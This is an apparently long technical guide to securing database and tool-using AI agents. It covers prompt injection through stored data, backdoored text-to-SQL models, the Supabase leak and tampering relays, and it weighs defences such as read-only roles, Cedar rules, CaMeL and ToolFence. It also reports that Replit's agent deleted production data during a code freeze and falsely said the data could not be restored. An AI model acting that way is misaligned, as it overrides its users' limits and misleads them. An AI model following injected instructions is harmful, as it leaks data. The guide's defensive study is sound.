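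Pedro and colleagues also planted text in job listings, which the chatbot read when answering other people's questions. One listing made it report that there were no jobs, and another made it run further queries. They tried seven attacks 30 times each. Six succeeded every time, and the seventh worked in 60% of attempts on one of the two kinds of chatbot.

Newer models still follow instructions hidden in stored data. In 2026, Wang and colleagues planted SQL in table cells and column comments, where an agent would read it while answering someone else's question. They counted an attack as successful if the agent did anything unauthorised as a result, even within a single response. They tried 25 versions on each system, so each success adds four percentage points to that system's attack success rate.

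| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| DB-GPT with GPT-5.2 | 48% |
| DB-GPT with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% |
| DB-GPT with Gemini 3 Flash | 24% |
| Google's BigQuery agent | 24% |
| Databricks Genie Code | 0% |

DB-GPT is an open-source framework for data analysis. The sample is so small that the comparison between models is only rough, but changing the model clearly didn't solve the problem. The latest models may resist better, as Claude Fable 5 did against malicious tool servers. Databricks' agent often cited a security or product policy when it refused, and Wang and colleagues recommend keeping such rules in the prompt throughout a session.

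Databricks' agent did much worse when the attacker only wanted a wrong answer. In these tests, a planted document contradicted the database, for example by telling the agent to multiply all revenue by 1.5. The agent's figure came within 10% of the attacker's target in 80% of tests on Databricks and 84% on BigQuery. No database permission prevents this, because the agent is allowed to read the document and runs only permitted queries. The operator has to tell the agent which source takes precedence.

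### Poisoned models and examples

An attacker can also tamper with the model before anyone installs it. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your LLM-based Text-to-SQL Models Secure?*, demonstrated an attack called ToxicSQL by fine-tuning small models on data that linked a trigger, such as a double question mark, to harmful SQL. The attacker uploads the model to a public site, where developers download it.

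In one version, the trigger makes the model put SQL's comment marker, `--`, in front of the `WHERE` condition, so the database ignores the rest of that line. If the shop relied on this model to write the tenant filter, a customer who typed two question marks by accident could receive everyone's orders.

With 4.47% of its training examples poisoned, T5-Base, a model with 220 million parameters, wrote working harmful SQL for up to 85.8% of questions containing a trigger. Its accuracy on ordinary questions was 60.9%, compared with 61.5% for a clean model, a drop that a developer would hardly notice. With 0.44% of the examples poisoned, about 31 of 7,000, the attack still worked on 79.4% of questions containing a trigger, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell to 56.3%. At 0.11%, the attack failed completely. The largest model that Lin and colleagues poisoned had 8 billion parameters, far fewer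 than the models behind most commercial agents.

An attacker who can't retrain the model may still be able to poison the examples in its prompt. *TrojanSQL*, an earlier attack, succeeded up to 99% of the time against fine-tuned models and 89% against prompted ones. In the related task of turning questions into charts, *VisPoison* (2024) reached 91% with poisoned examples in the prompt.

Generated SQL is exposed to this attack because the search chooses examples by similarity. An attacker who can add an example to the store can word its question to match the requests they want to affect, much as ToolHijacker does with tool descriptions. If a product automatically saves users' successful queries as examples, any user would be able to do this. Staff should therefore review each example before the search can return it. Row-level security limits the damage from malicious examples they miss, because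 a comment marker in the query can't remove a filter that the database applies.

### The Supabase demonstration

In mid-2025, the security company General Analysis showed how a support ticket could leak a company's private data through Supabase's MCP server. Tansive's *Runtime Defense Against Prompt Injection in Supabase MCP* describes a database that held support tickets, their messages and secret API tokens. An attacker submitted a ticket containing instructions for an AI agent. A developer later asked the agent in Cursor to list the latest tickets. The agent read the instructions, fetched the private data and wrote it into the ticket's message thread, where the attacker could read it.

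The database had row-level security, but it didn't apply to the agent. Cursor connected with `service_role`, which bypasses all row-level security policies, according to the demonstration quoted in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025). The missing control was a login with fewer rights. The agent needed to read tickets, but it could also read secrets and write messages that outsiders would see.

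Supabase wrote in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that it knew of no customer who had lost data this way. It had added a read-only mode, a setting that limits the agent to one project, and a way to switch off groups of tools. It had also wrapped query results in warnings not to follow instructions inside them, and tried using models to detect dangerous content. It found that these two measures reduced the risk but didn't remove it. Its main advice was never to connect an agent directly to production data, the live data of a running service.

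Supabase now recommends switching on read-only mode by default. In this mode, the server runs queries as a PostgreSQL user that can't write, and disables tools that change the project. This would have stopped the agent from writing the tokens into the ticket, but not from reading them.

### Replit's deleted database

The other well-known case involved no attacker. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had ordered a code freeze, meaning no further changes, but the agent deleted the app's production data anyway. Posts reproduced by LatestLY show that the agent told him the data was impossible to restore, but the restore function worked when he tried it.

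In one of the posts, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. The missing control was a separation between the development and live databases. A Replit spokesperson, quoted by the AI Incident Database, said that developers previously had to set this up by hand. The code freeze was only an instruction to the model, and nothing in the database enforced it.

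Replit made the separation automatic. According to Fortune (2025), Replit also improved its restore function and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not make changes. The agent can't modify the production database, according to Replit's current documentation.

An agent can still affect the live database in one indirect way. When a user publishes an app, Replit applies structural changes from the development database to the live one, including deleted tables and columns. If an agent deletes a column during development, publishing the app can therefore delete the live column and its data. A developer should check the list of structural changes before publishing.

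### Six guardrails, in order

Operators should start with **separate roles for reading and writing**. The shop's agent would normally use a role that can only read, and only from the tables it needs. A few reviewed functions, such as the one behind `issue_refund`, would use a second role that can make changes. With only the reading role, an agent can't delete data, whether by mistake or because of an injected instruction.

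The read-only restriction has to be set on the database role. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) examined Anthropic's reference MCP server for PostgreSQL, which tried to prevent writes by running each query inside a read-only transaction. The server accepted several statements at once, so an attacker could end the transaction with the first and delete every table with the next. Anthropic had withdrawn the server by August 2025, but people were still downloading one package of it 21,000 times a week.

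An agent with a read-only role can still leak data. Without needing write access to the database, it can read a secret and show it to the wrong person, or pass it to another tool that sends email or opens a web address.

The next control is **row-level security**, which limits whose data the agent can read. It keeps customer 42 from seeing customer 41's orders even if the search and the model both fail. By default, PostgreSQL exempts logins that own the tables or have the right to bypass policies, so the agent needs a login with neither privilege. Row-level security doesn't hide columns within a permitted row, so the operator has to block sensitive columns separately. An injected instruction that reaches customer 41's own session can still leak that customer's data.

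Analysts need totals across many customers, so their agents can't use such a narrow filter. Two totals that are harmless separately may then reveal a private figure together. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks for the total tax paid in all regions, then for the total in all regions except North, where only one taxpayer lives. The difference is that person's tax. Attacks of this kind succeeded in 16% of tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 28% with GPT-5.2. Refusing totals for small groups wouldn't stop this attack, because both groups are large. The system has to track what a session has already revealed or add random noise to the totals.

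**Bound parameters**, the parameterised queries described in the first section, stop the database from running text in an order number as SQL. They work best with stored queries, because the model doesn't write them. They don't check whether a value is the right one, so binding `customer_id` to 42 still leaks data if 42 is another customer's ID.

When the model writes SQL, **a parser** can inspect the query before it runs. A parser breaks a query into its parts, which lets ordinary code list the tables, columns and operations it uses. Fei and Yang used one called SQLGlot to do this for their benchmark's reference queries. In their notation, a query $Y$ is acceptable for role $r$ if

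$$\operatorname{Perm}(Y)\subseteq\Pi_r$$

where $\operatorname{Perm}(Y)$ is the set of permissions the query needs and $\Pi_r$ is the set the role has. The shop's parser would accept a single `SELECT` on `orders` and reject everything else, including a second statement and any function that isn't on an approved list. That last rule keeps `set_config` out. A parser may misread an unusual query that the database accepts, so it should add to the database's own permissions and never replace them.

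**Limits on rows and time** reduce the harm from queries that pass these checks. At 50 rows per query, copying 100,000 customers' records takes at least 2,000 queries, which gives a monitor time to detect the copying. A row limit doesn't stop someone who wants only one record, or keep the database from doing a huge amount of work to produce 50 rows.

Time limits address that problem. Wang and colleagues worded requests so that agents would write very slow queries. On LAMBDA, an open-source system, successful attacks of this type took on average 46 times as long as a normal request, and eight ran past a 30-minute cap. One query paired every row of a 13.8-million-row table with every row of another that size, which makes about 190 trillion pairs.

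The model should not be able to change the query time limit. Datadog Security Labs showed that SQL sent through the PostgreSQL server could change the limit, and that the change affected later users of the same connection. Some databases also keep running a query after the agent stops waiting for it. Apache Superset's *MCP Server Deployment & Authentication* warns that Superset can't cancel queries on BigQuery or Athena, and that a timeout doesn't guarantee the database has undone a write. An agent that retries without checking could make the same change twice.

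**Approval with a preview** comes last because it takes a person's time. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends letting users review and override generated SQL in critical applications such as finance and healthcare. Many people use these agents because they can't read SQL, so the preview should instead show the effect, such as "This will delete 48,212 orders." The program can find the affected rows with a read-only query, show them, and cancel the write if it would change any others.

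Approval catches large mistakes better than subtle ones. Supabase warns that people tire of approving every call, and that an attacker may push the important part of a request off the screen. The shop should ask for approval only before the agent changes something, and rely on the other guardrails for reads.

The shop can serve its customers with perhaps a dozen stored queries that take the customer number from the session. Its analysts ask less predictable questions, so they need generated SQL, which can run on a copy of the data without names or addresses. An open SQL tool is convenient for developers, but it should run on a test database.

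## Checking every call against fixed permissions

Database permissions protect customers' records because the database enforces them on every query, whoever wrote it. Tools that issue refunds or send email need similar protection, which can come from a policy engine, ordinary software outside the model that allows or refuses each call according to written rules.

Checking every call against fixed permissions adds a third step to the agent's work. The search returns a few tools, and the language model proposes a call by picking one and filling in its arguments. The policy engine then reads that exact call and decides whether it may run. It ignores the similarity scores, which don't measure permission, and the model's reasons, since text that tricks the model into making a call can also supply a convincing reason for it.

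*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) writes such a check as

$$g(\text{tool name},\ \text{arguments},\ \text{database state})\rightarrow\{\text{allow},\ \text{reject}\}$$

The check uses no language model and changes no data, so the same call on the same data always produces the same decision. After a refusal, the agent receives an error message instead of the tool's result and can plan again. This definition doesn't include the user's identity, which matters when an agent serves people with different access rights.

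Permission rules usually have four parts. The principal is the person or program making the request, the action is the operation, and the resource is what the operation acts on. A condition is any further test, such as a limit on the amount.

### A refund at Amazon's gateway

Amazon's AgentCore gateway, which offers semantic tool search, can also enforce permissions. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced this feature in March. It works outside the agent's code, and developers write its rules in Cedar, AWS's open-source language for permissions.

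AWS's *Policy Overview* explains how the gateway turns a tool call into a request to the policy engine. The principal comes from the caller's access token, which the company's login system issued. The action is the tool's name, the resource is the gateway, and conditions can test the tool's arguments.

Classmethod's *Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a rule that lets a refund role issue refunds under 200. Adapted to the online shop, it might look like this:

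```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ShopTools___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<the shop's gateway>"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "refund-agent" &&
  context.input.amount < 200
};
```

Suppose the shop's support staff use an agent behind this gateway. A trainee without the refund role asks what happened to an order a customer returned. The search wrongly ranks `issue_refund` above `lookup_order`, and the model calls `issue_refund` with an amount of 150. No rule permits this call, so the gateway refuses it and returns an error. The retrieval error delays the trainee by a few seconds, and the model can try `lookup_order` next.

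A colleague who has the refund role then asks the same question, and the search makes the same mistake. This time the role matches and 150 is under the limit, so the shop pays out a refund that nobody requested. The rule worked as written, but it only checks who is issuing a refund and how large it is, not whether the employee wanted to issue one.

| Signed-in employee | Proposed refund | Decision |
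|---|---|---|
| Trainee | 150, by mistake | Refused |
| Refund role | 250 | Refused |
| Refund role | 150, as intended | Allowed |
| Refund role | 150, by mistake | Allowed |

Code could catch some of these mistakes by checking the shop's records. It could require that the warehouse has received the return and that the refund is no larger than what the customer paid, minus earlier refunds. The Cedar rule above uses only the token and the arguments, so this check needs other software. For such cases, AWS offers interceptors, custom code that runs before or after a tool call, as described in HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. If the return has arrived but the employee only wanted its status, the mistaken refund would still pass these checks. Stopping it would require permissions derived from the particular request, or a person's approval.

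### Writing the rules

Cedar refuses any call that no rule permits, and a matching `forbid` rule overrides every `permit`. *Route Before Response* (2026) describes a customer-service design with the opposite default. Its rules run in order of priority, the first match decides, and a final rule allows every catalogue action that no earlier rule matched. The model can't override the result in either design. But if someone adds a privileged tool and forgets to write a rule for it, Cedar refuses calls to it and the other design allows them, so refusal is the better default for anything that moves money.

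Developers also have to decide what happens when a check crashes. The checks in *Reason Less, Verify More* let the call through in that case, to avoid blocking legitimate work. That may suit an order lookup, but a crashed refund check should stop the refund. AgentCore's log-only mode poses a similar danger because it records decisions without enforcing them. This is useful for testing, but a developer who forgets to switch modes has no protection.

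Small errors in a rule can change its meaning. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a limit of "$500 or less", but its rule tests for amounts below 500, which would refuse a refund of exactly $500. AWS also specifies three underscores before the tool's name, but some of its examples use two. A wrong name in a `permit` rule causes refusals that someone will notice, but in a `forbid` rule it would leave the tool unprotected. AWS checks each rule against the tools' definitions when a developer creates it, which should catch a wrong name, but testers should still try calls on both sides of every limit.

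The shop's rule still allows a refund of −150, and it allows three refunds of 150 in a row. Setting a minimum amount blocks the negative refund. For repeated refunds, AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* describes temporal rules, which take account of other calls in the same session. The developer's software has to create the session identifier and send it with each call. The model should have no control over that identifier, because a new one would probably start a new count. A limit on each order's total refunds, kept in the payment system, is harder to get around.

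*I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* (Jinno, 2026) describes a July 2026 test of a new option that lets rules call Amazon's content filters. These filters can add protection, but they can misjudge content, so a refund limit shouldn't depend on one.

### Rules for effects

In a banking test, *NOMOS* (2026) used three written rules to refuse all 183 calls that attackers tried to cause through prompt injection. Seven of the nine attack goals depended on who would receive a payment, and one rule covered them all by allowing transfers only to recipients the user had named or paid before. When an attack tried to send $30,000 in three instalments, the rule blocked it at the first. It also blocked a $0 transfer with stolen data in the memo field, which a limit on the amount would have allowed. An injected instruction could still divert a payment to someone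 the user had paid before.

A rule about one tool may leave other ways to get the same result. The shop's trainee can't call `issue_refund`, but the agent might have another tool that issues store credit or lowers the price of a past order. An agent that is refused one way may try another, as Anthropic (2026) reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The shop should therefore list every tool that can move value to a customer and apply one limit to all of them, preferably in the payment system.

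Several permitted calls can also together produce a forbidden result, which *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls semantic privilege escalation. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an auditor to receive only the totals from some invoices. An injected note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, an approved recipient. A rule that checks only the tool, the recipient and the file name would allow the transfer.

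One monitor records which data went into each file and passes that record on to any copy or transformed version the agent makes. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block calls, the share of tests in which one agent carried out an unsafe action fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work. The monitor treats everything the agent read as a possible influence on what it wrote, so it can block a harmless summary. That seems acceptable for a company's financial data but would be annoying for public web pages.

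### Filtering tools before the search

The operator can also use permissions earlier, to decide which tools the search may return. HKU SPACE's *Apply fine-grained access control with Bedrock AgentCore Gateway interceptors*, a copy of an AWS post, describes companies that need to filter first by permission and then by semantic search. If the search runs first and returns five tools, but the trainee may use only one, the model is left with one tool. Filtering by permission first gives it the best five that the trainee may use. It also prevents many pointless refusals and keeps the descriptions of forbidden tools out of the prompt.

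AgentCore applies its rules to the list of tools as well as to each call. When someone requests the list, the gateway has no arguments to check, so it includes every tool the person could call under some circumstances. An employee with the refund role therefore sees `issue_refund`, even though the gateway will refuse a refund of 250.

A filtered list can also go out of date, for example if a manager removes an employee's refund role during a conversation, after the agent has loaded the refund tool. The companies in the AWS post ruled out caching filtered lists for this reason, but even without caching, the tool's description may still be in the model's context.

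Hiding a tool from the model does not prevent calls to it. The tool's name could appear in an earlier conversation or an injected instruction, and a cached plan could contain the whole call. An executor that runs every call it receives would run these too.

AgentCore's rules also have a gap, since they apply only to MCP tools. MCP servers can also offer prompts (ready-made instructions) and resources (data such as files), and the gateway always allows requests for these. A company that publishes customer records as an MCP resource can't protect them with a Cedar rule at this gateway, so the server needs its own check.

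### Credentials and undocumented arguments

The policy engine can't stop an agent that has another way to reach the payment system. If the payment service's API key is in the prompt or in a file the agent can read, an injected instruction could lead the agent to call the service directly. The gateway should therefore hold the key and use it only after the policy engine has allowed the call.

The model doesn't need the user's access token either. The code around the model can attach it to each call. The token should identify the employee, not a shared account.

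Tokens should also be narrow. The example token in AWS's overview carries permission both to write refunds and to read administrative data, but a refund needs only the first. For each refund, the shop could issue a token that expires after a minute and works only once, for one order and up to a set amount, so a thief who copied it could do little with it. But the shop has to run a service that issues these tokens, and refunds stop if it fails. For harmless lookups, a token that lasts for the session is probably enough.

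Arguments also need a strict check, because a server may accept some that its documentation doesn't mention. In *HALLPERM*, Alam, Ahad and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would guess these undocumented arguments. They designed six tools, five of which had risky hidden options, such as `delete` in a file tool or `bcc` in a messaging tool. The models saw only the documented arguments, but their tasks called for the hidden ones.

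In 768 tests of 16 models, the models included a risky hidden argument in six calls (0.78%). All six came from Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models. None came from the eight commercial models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An instruction to use only documented arguments lowered the rate from 0.93% to 0.60%, but with so few cases the difference means little. The usual prompt also encouraged the models to attempt tasks their tool didn't seem to support, so the rate in ordinary use may be lower.

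Alam and colleagues also emphasise that in about 66% of tests, the model's text claimed or implied a power it didn't have, such as running code outside a sandbox (an isolated environment). They consider this a serious risk that argument checks miss. Such claims could mislead a user, but they don't show that anything unsafe would run, because the server acts on the call, not the explanation. Many of the requests had also asked for exactly these powers.

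Even a rate of 0.78% is too high for an option that deletes files. The gateway can easily prevent this by rejecting any call with an argument that isn't on the approved list, or a value of the wrong type or outside the permitted range. The tool's own server should run the same checks. If the shop's refund service has a hidden `skip_review` option, developers should remove it or require a separate permission for it, because an attacker who knows about it won't have to guess.

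### Changes after the model has chosen

Some agents reach their model through a relay, a service that forwards requests to model providers. Customers use relays to get lower prices or models that aren't available in their country. A relay usually decrypts the traffic before forwarding it, so the relay can read everything and change the model's tool call before the agent receives it.

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid relays and 400 free ones. One paid relay and eight free ones injected malicious code into tool calls. Seventeen used AWS credentials the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a planted account. Short tests can miss this behaviour. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, one relay changed instructions only after 50 requests, and another targeted sessions that ran commands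 without a person's approval.

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later study of 20 different relays offering GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, reports no confirmed injections in 3,332 responses to harmless coding and setup requests. But four relays returned tool calls when the request had disabled tools, and a fifth returned search calls when the request had offered no tools. None of this happened when the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, and they couldn't tell whether the relays or the models had caused it. The relays in this study had public prices and took cards or PayPal, whereas many in the first study were free services from online communities, so the results don't conflict. The unexpected calls are another reason to check whether each call uses a tool that the model was given.

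A policy engine placed between the relay and the tool checks the call as it arrives, including any changes. It refuses a changed call that breaks a rule, but it can't detect a change that the rules permit. To detect such a change, the agent needs proof of what the model produced, such as a digital signature from the model's provider.

| What happens | Policy engine | Provider's signature |
|---|---|---|
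| A relay raises a refund from 150 to 1,500 | Refuses the call | Exposes the change |
| A relay swaps in another refundable order | Allows the call | Exposes the change |
| Injected text makes the model choose a refund of 150 | Allows the call | Is valid |
| A relay copies a password from the traffic | Doesn't detect it | Doesn't detect it |

*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much damage a permitted change can do. On one agent benchmark, changing a single field redirected the agent in 89.1% of tasks while it still completed the user's task. Ordinary prompt injection succeeded in 42.6%.

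In one defence against tampering by relays, the provider signs the parts of the response that determine what runs, and a small program on the user's computer verifies the signature before anything runs. Signing the whole response wouldn't work, because honest relays make harmless changes to its format. The program also expects a signature on every response from a protected service, so a relay can't avoid the check by removing the signature. In tests on a widely used relay program, the defence rejected every altered response and no genuine ones, and increased response time by 0.0167%.

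Signing tool calls requires the provider's cooperation. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic signs Claude's reasoning and that Google's signatures for Gemini 3 also cover tool calls. These signatures are meant for the provider's own API, which checks the material when the agent sends it back. By then, the tool may already have run. Amazon Bedrock keeps audit logs but doesn't sign individual calls.

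Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, propose a method that doesn't need the provider's cooperation. The relay handles readable traffic only inside a hardware enclave, a protected part of the processor that even the relay's operator can't inspect. Before sending anything, the user's software checks which code the enclave is running. The method blocked all four types of relay attack they tested and added about six milliseconds per request. It also protects passwords in the traffic, which signatures alone can't do. But it works only if the relay's operator adopts it, which a dishonest operator won't do. Most companies can avoid the problem by connecting directly to the provider.

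### When to ask a person

Approval works badly when people have to give it constantly. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) argues that repeated prompts lead people to click "Allow" by reflex or to grant broader permissions than they intended. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval. Another category, with 31 reports, involved prompts that didn't explain what a command would do.

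"Always Allow" is risky because it usually lets an agent call a tool with any arguments. A user who lets an agent search a sales folder may have let it search the entire home directory. Li and colleagues built software that offers narrower choices, such as allowing searches in this folder only. On their benchmark, the software let through 98.3% of harmless calls without asking and caught 99.4% of calls that went beyond the user's permission. In a small user study, 15 of 16 participants preferred it to the usual prompts.

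Letting users write their own rules in advance may not help much. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studied people without professional software backgrounds. According to a summary in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The rules they wrote blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model review them, and participants explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. The company should therefore set the important limits itself.

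The content of the approval prompt also makes a large difference. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 approval decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. Each volunteer used one of four prompts.

| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
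| Also the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, so a person's approval should never override a fixed limit.

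For a refund, the approval prompt should show the customer, the order, the amount, whether the warehouse has received the return, and whether staff can reverse the payment. Code should take these facts from the shop's records, because an injected instruction could influence a summary written by the model. The approval should apply only to the exact call on the screen. If the amount or order number changes afterwards, the software has to request approval again.

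Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, recommend making clear whether an action is reversible. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the approvals may only reflect fatigue. When someone refuses a request, the approval prompt should let them reject the whole approach as well as the single action. Otherwise the agent may try again with a slightly different call.

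Approving 100 calls at 33 seconds each would take staff almost an hour. The shop should require approval only for rare calls that are expensive or hard to undo, such as refunds of 200 or more, changes to a customer's bank details, and messages to thousands of people. Order lookups need no approval. Refunds under 200 can go through automatically once they pass the checks against the shop's records, with the payment held for an hour so that staff can cancel a mistake.

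## Limiting an agent to what the user's task needs

Standing permissions left one case from the refund example unsolved. An employee with the refund role only asked about a returned order, but a mistaken refund of 150 still went through. The same problem arises with email, where an employee may be allowed to write to anyone, but a request to send one report to the accounts office requires only one email to one address.

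A task permission covers only what a single request needs. Software derives it from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted text, and discards it when the task ends. For the question about the returned order, the permission would let the agent read that order and do nothing else, so the refund call would fail regardless of what the search and the model had chosen. The standing rules still apply, because a task permission should only narrow what the user may do.

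*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) isolates the effect of permissions by replaying the same hijacked decisions under different ones. In one case, a user asked an agent running on Llama 3.2 3B to search a projects mailbox, and injected text led the model to choose a harmful action instead. The action ran under a broad credential, but every version of the task permission blocked it.

### Tracking where each argument came from

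A list of permitted tools isn't enough, because an attacker can change an argument to a permitted tool. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The task requires the page to influence the body of the email, but the page must not influence who receives it.

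Their system, PACT, gives every value *v* a set of sources $O(v)$ and a trust level $\tau(v)$. The levels run from trusted constants at the top, through the user's words and ordinary tool output, down to external content. When the agent combines two values, the result keeps all the sources and the lower trust level:

$$O(v)=O(v_1)\cup O(v_2),\qquad \tau(v)=\min\{\tau(v_1),\tau(v_2)\}$$

Before a call runs, ordinary code checks that each argument $v_i$ satisfies

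$$\tau(v_i)\ge\tau_i^{\min}\quad\text{and}\quad O(v_i)\cap F_i=\emptyset$$

where $\tau_i^{\min}$ is the lowest trust level allowed for that argument and $F_i$ is its set of forbidden sources. An email's recipient might need the trust level of the user's words, while its body can come from anywhere. An address copied from the web page into a file and read back later still has the page among its sources, so the copying doesn't make it acceptable.

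PACT needs both different rules for different arguments and tracking of sources from one step to the next. In controlled tests with correct labels, it blocked every attack and allowed every legitimate task. When Fan and colleagues applied one rule to all arguments, it still blocked every attack, but only 40% of legitimate tasks were completed. When they stopped tracking sources between steps, all legitimate tasks still worked, but it blocked only 80% of attacks.

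Real tools don't come with correct labels. On 20 real MCP tools, PACT's automatic labelling identified an argument's role correctly 87.1% of the time and a value's source 77.4% of the time.

### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL in 2025, and researchers usually compare later designs with it. It builds on Simon Willison's earlier proposal to divide the agent's work between two models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the design, a privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in restricted Python that fixes which tools run and how results pass from one to the next. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts particular facts from it. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.

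Suppose an employee asks the agent to send a receipt to the address given in a customer's email. The plan is to read the email, extract the address with the quarantined model, and send the receipt there. Text in the email can't add a refund to this plan, but it can make the quarantined model return the wrong address. CaMeL therefore also tags each value with its sources and the people allowed to read it. Before each call, a policy written in Python checks the arguments and their tags and allows or blocks the call. In a worked example in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), an address extracted from an email is still marked untrusted when it reaches the message's recipient field.

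The tags that list who may read each piece of data prevent a different leak. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a plan that reads a user's private notes and a stranger's email, asks the quarantined model for a reply, and sends it to the stranger. An instruction in the email can make the model quote the notes in its reply. The tags mark the reply as private because one of its inputs was private, so the monitor refuses to send a reply that would otherwise go out. A refusal can still leak information if the attacker can see the call's arguments, so error messages that outsiders can read should name only the tool.

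CaMeL's main drawback is that it fails many ordinary tasks. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office work, Fan and colleagues found that CaMeL blocked all 27 attack goals but completed only 30.9% of tasks. PACT also blocked all 27 and completed 46.4%. The undefended agent blocked 24 and completed 59.8%. Fan and colleagues attribute CaMeL's lower completion rate to judging each call as a whole. But according to *CaMeLoT*, CaMeL's policies receive the tags of each argument, so a developer could write rules in CaMeL that judge each argument separately. A plan written in advance also causes problems when the right next step depends on what the agent finds.

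### ToolFence

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) keeps the usual loop, in which the model reads each result before choosing its next call, and puts controls around it. Before the agent starts, a separate model reads the user's request and writes the permissions. Each permission names a tool, the type of effect it has (such as reading, communicating or moving money), how many times the agent may use it, and where each argument must come from. An argument can be fixed to an exact value from the request or a trusted record, tied to a particular field in another tool's output, or left free if it carries no authority.

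ToolFence keeps two lists of tools. The agent gets a catalogue that may contain text written by outsiders, and a separate reviewed list records each tool's arguments and effects. The model that writes the permissions is never given publishers' tool descriptions, so a description written to make the agent select a tool, as in ToolHijacker, can influence what the agent proposes but not what it is allowed to do. Code also replaces the model's labels with those from the reviewed list, so a payment can't be treated as a read.

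A monitor made of ordinary code then checks every call. Li and colleagues describe it as a Petri net, a diagram of a process in which tokens move between places. Tool outputs go into a place for data, and only the user's request or an approved extension can put a token in the place for permissions. An instruction injected into a tool output therefore can't grant permissions, however convincing it is.

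In their example, injected text tries to redirect a $100 payment. The same steps apply to an email. Suppose an employee asks the shop's agent to email the October returns report to accounts@shop.example. The permissions allow the agent to read that report and send one email, only to that address. A customer's comment in the report contains an instruction to send the report to billing@other.example.

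| The agent proposes to | The monitor finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the October report | The request names this report | The call runs |
| Email it to billing@other.example | The recipient differs from the fixed value | The monitor refuses, and one email remains |
| Email it to accounts@shop.example | Everything matches | The call runs, and no emails remain |
| Send the same email again | The permission is used up | The monitor refuses |
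| Issue a refund | No permission covers this tool | The proposal goes to a judge |

ToolFence uses the judge, another isolated model, when a legitimate step is missing from the original permissions. The judge reads the user's request and a description of the missing permission, including where each argument would come from. ToolFence instructs it to refuse if the agent made up a sensitive value, such as a recipient, or if the action serves a goal the user didn't ask for. If the judge approves, the agent has to propose the call again, and the monitor checks the actual values.

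Li and colleagues tested four models on four benchmarks. ToolFence had the lowest attack success rate, or tied for it, in 15 of the 16 combinations, and the other exceeded the model's context window. For Qwen3-max, the table lists the attack success rate, then the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Benchmark | No defence | CaMeL | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 21.2% / 66.3% | 0.0% / 43.1% | 0.0% / 64.3% |
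| Agent Security Bench | 40.2% / 71.5% | 10.4% / 45.3% | 4.2% / 67.2% |
| MCPTox, with poisoned tool descriptions | 38.1% / 67.2% | 12.3% / 44.4% | 6.1% / 65.4% |
| AgentLAB, with attacks spread over many steps | 76.3% / 62.4% | 35.2% / 40.1% | 29.4% / 61.1% |

On 200 AgentDojo cases with the same model, ToolFence raised the average time from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds, a factor of 1.63. CaMeL raised it to 81.7 seconds, a factor of 12.95, because it has to write a program and often repair it.

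ToolFence's argument checks provide most of its security, and its judge helps the agent complete tasks under attack. With Llama 3.3 70B on Agent Security Bench, the full system had an attack success rate of 5.1% and completed 44.3% of tasks under attack. Removing the argument checks raised attack success to 24.0% and hardly changed completion, at 45.0%. Removing the judge reduced completion to 35.8%, with attack success at 4.8%.

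The zeros on AgentDojo are encouraging, but Li and colleagues used fixed attack texts there. An attacker who adapts to ToolFence may do better.

### SecureClaw

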